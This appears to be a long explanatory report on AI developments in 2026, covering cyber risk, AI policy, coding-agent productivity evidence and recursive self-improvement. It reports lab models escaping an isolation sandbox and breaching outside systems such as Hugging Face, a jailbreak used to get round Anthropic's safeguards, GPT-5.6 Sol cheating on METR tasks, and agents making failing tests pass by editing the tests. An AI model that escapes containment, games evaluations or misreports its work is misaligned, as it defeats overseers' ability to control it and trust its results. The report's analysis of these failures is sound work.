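The agency expects worse to come. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* warns of AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years. It blames "tech on the cheap", saying years of underspending left old weaknesses in place. In December another official argued in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability* that progress in the leading models changes the risk for every organisation.

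### The November outages

Between 11 and 17 November, failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA), and a network fault grounded flights across the United States. Many people suspected AI. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that the government and the companies had found no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the failures. Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage.

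The US director of national intelligence connected AI to the NSA's outage only indirectly, by attributing the outage to patching. Every update carries a small risk of breaking something, and an organisation that installs many updates in a hurry has less time to test each one. A security team that patches faster because of Mythos may cause more outages. The right speed depends on how likely attackers are to exploit a given flaw. If only 1.4% of recorded flaws are ever attacked, rushing every patch is a poor policy, and a good way to identify the urgent ones would be very useful.

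### Accidents at the laboratories

Some AI companies also failed to control their own agents. According to Martin's September article, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems over the summer while the companies were evaluating the models' security skills. The models mostly used simple methods.

In the most serious case publicly known in any detail, an OpenAI model was behind a breach at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI disclosed in August that the model had bypassed an internal mechanism meant to isolate it from the web (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*). On 29 September, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating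 ambition*, called this period the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet.

These accidents are the closest thing so far to the practice Hassabis seemed to have in mind. An agent exceeded its limits, the damage was small enough to survive, and the developer could find out which barrier had failed. The report about OpenAI's executives is more worrying than the technical failure. If staff gave a correct warning and managers set it aside, better barriers alone will not fix the problem.

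### An order to test models, without the obligation

Hassabis told Axios in May that work on safety "needs to be accelerated" and that this was a good moment to "strike while the iron is hot". He was referring to the executive order, then pending, that would have required tests before release.

Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI had already agreed on 5 May to let US officials examine new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was to assess the models for risks from cyberattacks and other misuse.

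PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reports that President Trump signed the order on 2 June, less than two weeks after postponing a signing ceremony for a similar policy because he feared it could weaken America's technological lead. The postponement therefore came during or after the week of Google's conference.

The signed version, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets up a voluntary procedure. The Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, design a classified test of hacking ability. The NSA's director then sets the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the developer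 and the government choose together. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Under the order, nothing in this procedure authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

Hassabis had welcomed something stronger. A laboratory can decline the test if it expects a bad result, and outsiders cannot check the threshold because it is classified. The test also covers only hacking, so a model that was poor at breaking into computers but very good at deceiving its overseers, or at speeding up AI research, would not qualify as a covered model.

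The order is firmer about defence, where it instructs the government's own agencies. They had 30 days to form a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and decide which patches should come first. They also had to help small operators, including rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, get security tools. Both instructions match the weaknesses exposed in the summer and autumn, when patching was the bottleneck and organisations without large security teams were at greatest risk.

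### The June directive

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the government issued Anthropic an export-control directive that barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer to ensure it complied. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the directive as an escalation in the use of export controls on AI. It advises companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality.

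The government's reasons are known mainly from Anthropic, which objected to them. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic said the demonstration it reviewed used a jailbreak to find a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without one.

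Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private firms had spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards. No tester had found a jailbreak that worked broadly, but Anthropic admitted that somebody probably would eventually, so it aimed to make jailbreaks narrow or expensive and to catch misuse by monitoring. The company argued that new releases would stop across the industry if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak. It accepted, though, that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair process set out in law.

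The directive did not contradict the order, which ruled out compulsory approval only under its own testing procedure and did not change export-control law. But Anthropic, which had tested its safeguards with the government in the weeks before launch, still had to withdraw its product in an afternoon. The government later lifted the controls, and Anthropic restored Mythos 5 for some US organisations.

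The June directive showed that the US government could take a leading model off the market within hours, which nobody had been sure of in May. Beyond that, other laboratories could learn little from it, and most of the lessons went to Anthropic and the officials involved. If Anthropic's account is right, the government never published the standard that Fable 5 had failed, so a competitor could not know what to avoid. Air crash investigators, by contrast, publish their findings so that every airline can use them.

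### The White House accord

The US government's main response to the summer's failures was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also signed. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so signing the accord did not commit anyone to a view about superhuman machines.

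Under the one-page accord, as Deutscher describes it, each company should have internal controls that track what its models can do in sensitive areas such as biology, evaluate their alignment and stop them from launching cyberattacks. A dedicated team should run the controls, and an outside auditor should check that they work. An independent board committee should oversee the team, read the auditor's reports and make sure the company deals with any risks. The companies had already adopted several of these practices, so the accord changes less than its terms suggest. OpenAI already had a mechanism to isolate its models before the Hugging Face breach, but it failed.

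Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu described it as self-regulation, though its mention of future "laws or regulations" leaves room for stricter rules. The signatories also disagreed about what it had achieved. Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, treated it as proof that the companies had accepted responsibility for safety.

A government task force then took over. Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) said in early October that the task force would have 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, which suggests a deadline around the start of February 2027. The task force adopted its charter in mid-October, according to Gold's *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026). On 3 December, its chairs and the companies agreed on the first official deadlines for four central goals of the accord,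 according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), which quoted Semafor.

The companies are to hire their outside auditors by 31 December. According to the Chinese financial site CFi.CN, they are also to have internal safety teams by then and to publish a plan for technical controls in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported that minimum standards for the controls and reviews by company boards will follow in January.

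The companies will choose their auditors a month before anyone has settled the minimum standards that the auditors are to check. Financial auditors follow detailed rules and can be sued if they approve false figures. Auditors of AI controls will at first have no such rules and little case law, and the companies they examine will pay them. The first audits could still be useful if they show which controls an outsider can verify. But under the accord, the auditors report to the board and no one has to publish their reports, so the public may never learn which controls those are.

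### What Hassabis asked for

Hassabis repeatedly called for action during these months but was rarely specific. In May he said he was discussing possible safety measures with the heads of other leading laboratories, but he declined to describe the measures. In an essay published on X in July, he wrote that AGI was "only a few short years away" and called the time left a "precious window". In TechRadar's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'*, the columnist Eric Hal Schwartz described the essay as more nervous than Hassabis's earlier writing and interpreted it as a call for some form of regulation.

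On 16 September Google and Google DeepMind opened the DeepMind Institute, a forum for research on how AGI will affect society. Hassabis leads it with Shane Legg, his DeepMind co-founder and the institute's managing editor, and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google. Curi (2026) reported in *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* that the institute's first publications covered economic policy for AGI, the transparency of models' reasoning, global access and human flourishing. The three leaders wrote in an introductory essay that society needs broad debate to reach a consensus on how to respond.

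Hassabis sounded more like an opponent of regulation in October, when he warned in the Wall Street Journal interview that bad rules are worse than none. According to 程, he thought governments that acted now would almost certainly get the rules wrong. He also thought curing major diseases would do more than any argument to win the public over to AI.

His position had probably changed less than it appears from this sequence, since he could want more tests and still oppose detailed rules about what a model may do. If so, the May call to speed up safety work, the July essay and the October warning are consistent, and the institute is a place to work out what good rules would be.

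A forum that hopes for a consensus among researchers, companies and the public will find it hard to reach one in the two to three years that Hassabis now expects before AGI. If regulation must wait for understanding and AGI arrives first, companies will in practice regulate themselves, as they do under the September accord. Hassabis could avoid that by saying what evidence would persuade him to support a binding rule. A standard such as "no release if the model fails this test" would be narrow enough for a government to write now and easy to replace later.

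### Are economists taking AI seriously?

Part of Hassabis's complaint about economists was that some still ask where AI appears in GDP.

In November, Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that building data centres had so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%. Including the effect of the accompanying stock-market boom, the gain was about 0.6%. The investment is enormous, but most of it goes on imports, which do not count towards GDP. Furman called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

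These figures are compatible with Hassabis's claim that coding agents make engineers much more productive, because a large effect on a small group can be hard to see in national statistics. Suppose programmers produce 2% of a country's output. If agents let them all produce 50% more, total output would rise by 1%, spread over the years the change took. Because engineers are a small part of the economy, their productivity is also weak evidence of a wider economic transformation.

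Some economists expect little from AI. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu multiplied the share of tasks that AI could profitably take over within ten years, about 4.6%, by an average cost saving of about 14%, and estimated a productivity gain of roughly 0.66% over the decade. The arithmetic is sound, but the inputs came from studies of early language models, and the calculation leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up research itself. Anyone who expects AGI by 2030 would reject the 4.6%, and Hassabis's criticism applies fairly well to readers who treat the estimate as a ceiling.

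Some economists already take AGI about as seriously as Hassabis could wish. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh defined AGI as AI that can perform every task a human can, and asked what would happen to wages. In their model, tasks differ in complexity and machines gradually take over harder ones. If there are always enough tasks too complex for machines, wages can rise forever. If human abilities have a limit and machines reach it, wages collapse. Wages can also fall before that, if automation spreads faster than businesses can build up the capital that makes the remaining workers productive. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones asked how much risk of human extinction a society should accept in exchange for faster growth. He found that the answer depends heavily on how quickly people stop valuing extra consumption as they get richer. *A Research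 Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Ajay Agrawal, sets out nine large questions for the field.

The evidence on jobs is more mixed. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used monthly records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. They compared young workers in occupations highly exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, with workers in less exposed occupations at the same companies. Comparing workers within a company removes the effect of company-wide changes, such as a bad year for sales. In the August 2025 version, employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to the others since late 2022. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such fall. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people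 use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks. A problem specific to certain occupations, such as a slump in hiring programmers after the pandemic, could still explain part of the result, although the pattern remained when the economists excluded computing jobs.

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, found that workers in Denmark who used chatbots saved about 3% of their time on average, but their earnings and hours did not change. In 2023 and 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. The data were precise enough to rule out an average effect on earnings or hours larger than 1%.

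The American and Danish findings can both be right, because an employer that stops hiring beginners ends up with fewer young workers without cutting current employees' pay. But both studies ended before the practice year began and cover a period when most workers used AI as a chatbot, so they provide little evidence about agents that can carry out a whole assignment. An economist could study agents' effects by repeating the ADP comparison with 2026 data, separating companies that use agents from those that use only chatbots.

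### Lessons learned and lessons announced

Software companies have learned to repair flaws faster. By late May, the latest release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times its usual number of patches, and Oracle was finding and fixing vulnerabilities several times faster than before. Many of Anthropic's partners had begun using Mythos to write patches and to check new code before release, which stops some flaws from reaching customers. These changes should last, because each one saves the company trouble whether or not AGI arrives. Volunteers who maintain open-source software and organisations with weak security have gained much less, and the autumn's attackers successfully exploited the kind of neglect that better tools at leading companies do not fix.

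Anthropic also made staged releases of powerful models routine. In April it had to improvise a list of partners, but in October it divided its programme for security professionals into three levels of access for different kinds of work. This does not show whether stages and filters would contain a much more capable system, which might have abilities other than hacking.

Most of what governments have done so far is announce plans. The executive order offers companies a voluntary test, and the accord has dates for its auditors and minimum standards but no results yet. The government did use its power in the June directive, but it didn't publish its reasons, so it has not yet shown that it can act predictably. The first check comes on 31 December, when it will be clear whether each of the six companies has an outside auditor. A harder check will come when an auditor finds a serious fault shortly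 before a profitable release and the company has to decide whether to delay.

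## How capable are coding agents, and how much more productive do they make engineers?

Hassabis told Axios that coding agents were making engineers "much more productive". For that to be true, the agents have to program well, and engineers have to save time even after explaining the task, checking the result and fixing its mistakes. The evidence that agents program well is strong and gets stronger every few months. There is much less evidence about how much time they save, partly because so many programmers now refuse to work without AI that researchers struggle to find a comparison group.

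### How a coding agent works

Suppose an online shop sometimes charges customers twice, and an engineer tells a coding agent to fix it. The work goes roughly like this:

1. The harness sends the model the engineer's instruction, a list of the tools it can use and any standing rules for the project. The model searches the shop's files and reads the code that handles payments.
2. The model writes a plan. It might decide to reproduce the fault first, and then make the program ignore a second payment for the same order.
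3. The model writes its changes as text, and the harness applies them to the files.
4. The harness runs the project's tests, which are small programs that check whether the software does what it should. It does this in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes can't reach real customers.
5. The harness sends the results back to the model. Perhaps the double charges have stopped, but refunds no longer work.
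6. The model looks for the reason, edits the code again and reruns the tests. It carries on until everything passes, the budget runs out or it needs to ask the engineer a question.

The engineer then reviews the change and decides whether to merge it into the shop's software. Testing and correcting in a loop makes an agent much more useful than a chatbot, because the model's first attempt doesn't have to be right. The main weakness of this loop is that the agent can correct only the errors that the tests detect. If no test covers refunds, the agent may finish with refunds broken. It may also get a failing test to pass by changing the test.

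A harness can run many agents at once. Typically a lead agent divides up the job, gives each part to a subagent with its own instructions and workspace, and combines the results. Google's *100 things we announced at I/O 2026* (2026) gives the example of one agent coding a website while another makes the brand images. Antigravity also lets an agent start a slow job and do other work while it runs. Google said that teams of subagents were reducing several days of engineering work to hours or even minutes, though it offered the feature only as an early preview.

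Parallel work saves the most time when the parts are independent. If one agent changes how a program stores addresses while another writes the code that reads them, both parts may pass their own tests and then fail when combined. Someone has to decide how the parts will connect before the work starts, and test the whole program afterwards.

### The operating system for under $1,000

In a Google demonstration in May, Antigravity 2.0 built an operating system for less than $1,000. The task suited this method well. Different agents can build different parts of an operating system because each part has a fairly clear job, such as sharing memory between programs, reading the disk or drawing on the screen, and it is obvious whether the machine starts up. The demonstration is good evidence that agents can keep a large job on course, at least once, for very little money. At $150 an hour, $1,000 would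 pay for less than seven hours of a programmer's work.

Google's demonstration is poor evidence of how often such a project succeeds, since Google chose what to present. Operating systems are also among the best-documented programs. Textbooks explain how to write one, and the complete code of several, including Linux, is public, so the model had plenty of examples to learn from. Building a new system also doesn't test whether the model can change software without breaking it for existing users, which takes up much of engineers' time.

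A successful demonstration also reveals little about quality. A working operating system can contain a serious fault that goes unnoticed for decades, like the one Mythos found in OpenBSD. Semafor estimated that the job would once have taken months, but no team of engineers built the same system for comparison.

### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known measure of what agents can do, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task at which METR predicts that a model will succeed half the time, based on how long a human expert needs for the task. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent works on them. Agents usually finish them several times faster than a person.

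METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, has them attempt most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. The curve has this form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half. For the 80% horizon, (t/h)^β must equal 1/4, so t = h × 4^(−1/β). If β were 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have an 80% horizon of only 10 hours. The 80% figure matters more to a company that wants reliable work.

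An agent's success rate also varies a lot between tasks of the same length, which a 50% horizon doesn't show. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An engineer who knows which tasks an agent can do reliably can get far more out of it than you would expect from its average success rate.

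The horizon has grown rapidly. The early figures in the table come from METR and *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), and the figures for the two Claude models come from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The latest value comes from Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which cites The Information.

| Model | Year of release | 50% time horizon |
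|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| o3 | 2025 | About 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | About 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | About a working week |

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with an optimistic estimate of about 40 hours. If a working week is 40 hours, GPT-6 Astra reached that optimistic estimate in September. The horizon doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. According to Faisal, it now doubles about every 3.6 months, which means it grows tenfold each year.

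### How far to trust the numbers

METR published its latest results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". By May, METR was warning that its time-horizon estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. Only 5 of its 228 tasks took people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, so a few lucky or unlucky results could change an estimate a lot. Opus 4.6's estimated horizon of 12 hours had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR also relied more often on guesses about how long a person would need for the longest tasks. The November update added much longer tasks to address these problems.

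Cheating is harder to deal with. In June, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated on some of the tasks. The model's time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, about 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR didn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Engineers face a similar problem when an agent reports that all the tests pass, because they have to find out whether it fixed the program or got round the tests.

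Outsiders who reanalysed METR's data have found the trend more reliable than the individual time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long humans take to complete the tasks, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3, so a 40-hour horizon could really be 17 or 92 hours. ErnestScribbler could not check whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger programmers, which could also change the doubling time.

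METR's curve assumes that equal multiples of human time are equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A model therefore needs little improvement to go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon, but much more to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the earlier growth took less improvement than it seemed to. This applies less to the growth of 2026, because outside the 2-to-30-minute range difficulty rises roughly as METR assumed.

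A bigger doubt is whether METR's tasks resemble engineers' work. The tasks are self-contained and precisely specified, and a computer can score the answers. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours without knowing the project. Training by trial and error also improves models most easily on problems with checkable answers. For the November update, METR therefore added tasks that depend on judgement, and the models did badly. When asked to design new tests of AI, they produced none that METR's researchers considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

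### Would anyone merge the code?

For years, AI companies compared their coding models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from open-source software. An agent's solution counted if it passed the project's tests. In February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Models had seen some of the problems during training, so a high score could come partly from memory. Many of the tests OpenAI audited also rejected correct solutions.

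*AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* reports that maintainers, the people responsible for a project, rejected half of the AI-written changes they reviewed, even though the changes had passed fairly. The rejected changes were of poor quality or broke the project's conventions. A change can fix the fault and still be so convoluted that the next engineer struggles to understand it.

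FrontierCode, from the coding company Cognition, tests whether a maintainer would accept an agent's code change. More than 20 maintainers built the first version's tasks from projects they look after, spending over 40 hours on each task, according to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*. They also defined what "mergeable" means in their own projects. In the second version, Cognition scored each submission against a weighted list of criteria, but gave it zero if it failed any criterion that would block a merge, according to *FrontierCode 1.1* from the research group Epoch AI. Cognition also gave zero to agents that had looked up the solution online.

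Cognition launched the FrontierCode 2.0 benchmark in October. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports a best score of 49.1% on it, for Fable 5.2. If the scoring still works as it did in version 1.1, 49.1% is an average score, and the share of changes that a maintainer would merge could be different. Either way, the best agents still fall well short of what maintainers want on hard problems.

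Epoch AI tested six leading models on tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the most detailed published figures on ordinary work inside an AI company. In October, OpenAI's agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. METR put GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about a week at the time, yet by OpenAI's measure agents could handle slightly less than half of two-to-four-hour tasks alone.

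Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this gap proves the well-known forecasts are far too optimistic. Naam calculates that, at 80% reliability, horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because METR gives its agents tasks it knows are possible, while some of the tasks a researcher hands over may be vague or impossible. OpenAI's measure also counts only work that needed no help, but an agent that an engineer corrects once during a job that would have taken all day may still save most of the day.

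Such corrections are common. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks at OpenAI needed at least one human intervention, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, which covered an earlier six-month period. Horizons therefore measure how hard a job an agent can attempt, not how much of an engineer's time it saves.

### Google's figures

Google's most quoted figure is the share of its new code that AI writes. It was 25% in October 2024, 50% in autumn 2025 and 75% in spring 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Human developers review the code.

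The share of code written by AI can rise without anyone getting more done. Google's engineers wrote 75% of its new code by hand in 2024 and 25% in 2026. If they wrote the same amount by hand in both years, the total tripled. If the total stayed the same, they wrote a third as much by hand in 2026 and agents wrote the rest. The published shares are consistent with either case.

Even if the total did triple, more code is not necessarily more useful work. An agent may write 200 lines where a good engineer would have written 20, and sometimes the best fix is to delete code. Engineers also do much more than write code. If coding takes up 30% of their week and agents do three quarters of that coding, engineers save at most 22.5% of the week. That is enough time for about 29% more work, before subtracting the time spent reviewing the agents' code.

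Token counts, such as the sixfold rise Pichai reported in May, are an even worse measure of productivity, because agents use tokens whether or not they succeed. Agents reread the same files at many steps, several may attempt the same job, and one that fails 20 times uses more tokens than one that succeeds immediately. Token use would also rise if engineers just switched from a tool that completes lines to one that works for hours. The increase shows that engineers were eager to use the tools, which is weak evidence that they found them worthwhile.

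Google's best evidence is that agents and developers completed a complex code migration (moving software from one system or version to another) six times faster than a year earlier. This figure at least measures time, but Google selected the example, and migrations are close to ideal for agents. The software should behave the same afterwards, so the old tests can check the new code, and similar changes recur across many files. The sixfold gain is believable for a migration, but it is weak evidence about the rest of an engineer's work.

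### What happened when researchers ran trials

Randomised trials can measure AI's effect on productivity directly because they assign access to AI at random. Before agents were common, Google ran one in which 96 of its engineers worked on a complex task. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis et al., 2024) estimated that AI features cut the time they took by about 21%, with a wide margin of error.

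A year later, METR got the opposite result in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do anyway, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The programmers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterward they still believed it had saved them 20%.

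The kind of work probably explains much of the difference between the trials. Domenic, one of METR's participants, worked on jsdom, which aims to reproduce most of a web browser's engine in JavaScript. Someone who has known such a program for years can often go straight to the line that needs changing, so explaining the problem to an AI and checking its answer may take longer than making the change by hand.

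The 19% figure describes tools that programmers used between February and June 2025, and it is now mostly out of date. The participants' mistake about their own speed matters more today, because much of the evidence for large gains is engineers saying they feel faster.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, 10 of them from the first study. They worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 projects. The table uses the figures METR (2026) published in February. A minus sign means tasks took less time with AI.

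| Group | Programmers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning programmers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new programmers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

An 18% saving would let a programmer finish about 22% more tasks in the same hours. But both intervals from the second trial include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group. METR called the data an unreliable signal. Bowley (2026) complained in *METR’s developer productivity research* that people were sharing the 18% as a new finding anyway.

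The trial failed partly because AI had become popular. Many programmers did not want to do half their work without it, so those who expected the most from it tended not to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged people too. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they were withholding some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One admitted to avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it.

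Leaving out a few such tasks can greatly change the result. For example, if AI saves 5% on nine tasks that take 5 hours each by hand, a trial of those nine would find a saving of 5%. With a tenth task that AI shortens from 20 hours to 2, the total would fall from 65 hours to just under 45, a saving of 31%.

METR concluded that its estimates were probably lower bounds, and that programmers in early 2026 were likely getting more out of AI than a year before. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* reanalysed the data, filling in the missing people and tasks with values deliberately chosen to favour large gains, and found a speed-up of 20%. This was not meant as a best guess, but it suggests that correcting for moderate selection would not turn METR's results into a doubling of speed. The true gain could be larger if the missing tasks were as extreme as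 the one that shrank from 20 hours to 2.

Other problems make the measurements harder to interpret. Some participants ran an agent on one task while they worked on another, which made it hard to tell how long each took. Others chose different kinds of work when they had AI, or wrote more tests and documentation. With AI, an engineer might spend the same four hours and produce something better, or spend half the time on something that nobody needed.

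METR is considering other designs, but each has a drawback. It could assign fixed tasks, which programmers couldn't withhold but which would be less like their real work. It could also have some participants use AI for every task and others for none. That would stop them from choosing tasks strategically, but even more people would refuse to join.

### How much is "much more"?

When Hassabis made his claim in May, the evidence from controlled trials supported a gain of perhaps 20% for some programmers and was compatible with no gain for others. It did not support a doubling of output for engineers as a group. However, these trials used tools from 2025 or earlier, and the best models' horizons have since risen from about five hours to about a week. The gains have almost certainly grown, but the number of hours saved can't be calculated from longer horizons.

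The claim that agents make engineers much more productive is easiest to defend for work with a clear goal and good tests, such as migrations, well-described bugs and small new programs. For such work, the sixfold gain on a migration and the task that fell from 20 hours to 2 may be only slightly unusual. The claim is harder to defend for specialists changing large programs they already know well, since they have the least to gain from help and the strictest standards for what they merge. Agents add least when the hard part is deciding what to build or whether a design is good.

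Most engineers, even at AI companies, do a mixture of these tasks. OpenAI estimated that its agents succeeded without help 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, but 25% of the time when writing the code that runs finished models for users. How much work an engineer can hand over to agents therefore depends on which tasks make up the job.

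## What separates soft self-improvement from AI that improves itself?

In what Hassabis called soft self-improvement, coding agents help engineers but people still direct the work. In 1965, I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, proposed a stronger idea, that machines could take over the whole job of building better machines. Discussions of recursive self-improvement still tend to start from his argument.

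### Good's argument

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine "could design even better machines". Those machines would be better designers still, and Good thought the result would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

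In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) restated the argument as a series of premises to find out what it assumes. Somebody has to build the first machine that is more intelligent than people, and nothing, such as a war or a decision to stop, can prevent it from using its abilities. Most importantly, each increase in intelligence has to bring a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis and considers it the most promising premise to attack. If the first machine is 10% more intelligent than its designer, the next improves on it by only 5%, the one after by 2.5%, and so on, the improvements never stop, but no machine gets more than about 21% beyond the original designer. The thesis would also fail if intelligence has an upper limit, or if more intelligent systems are not better designers.

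Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that an intelligence explosion requires growth to stay very fast while intelligence increases many times over, and that fast growth often levels off. A famous 1960 model had the world's population reaching infinity by 2026 if past growth trends continued. The objection is a good reason to doubt Good's "unquestionably", but it doesn't rule out the process starting and running for a while.

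Chalmers also noticed that the argument does not require general intelligence. It works for any ability, as long as having more of it makes a system proportionately better at building systems that have it. One of his examples was programming, which is why coding agents matter so much here. But being better at programming helps a system build better models only to the extent that building models consists of programming.

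Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in "self-improvement" refers to. In Good's version, one machine designs another, so no machine has to rewrite itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) applies the same point to current research, where agents, people, automatic tests and data centres can together form a system that improves. Giving AI more of the work makes the process recursive only if each round's improvements also help the next.

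### Who does which part of the work?

Most AI laboratories divide AI R&D between research scientists and research engineers. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop with researchers from the leading companies, describes the two roles. Scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and decide which ideas deserve computing power. Engineers write the code for an experiment, keep it from crashing, fix bugs and collect data.

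The table breaks model development into stages. It relies mainly on Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which describes the company's own work up to May 2026, so the balance may differ at other laboratories.

| Stage | Who did it in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Choosing a goal | People |
| Forming a hypothesis | Mostly people, with growing help from AI |
| Coding | Mostly AI, with people directing and reviewing |
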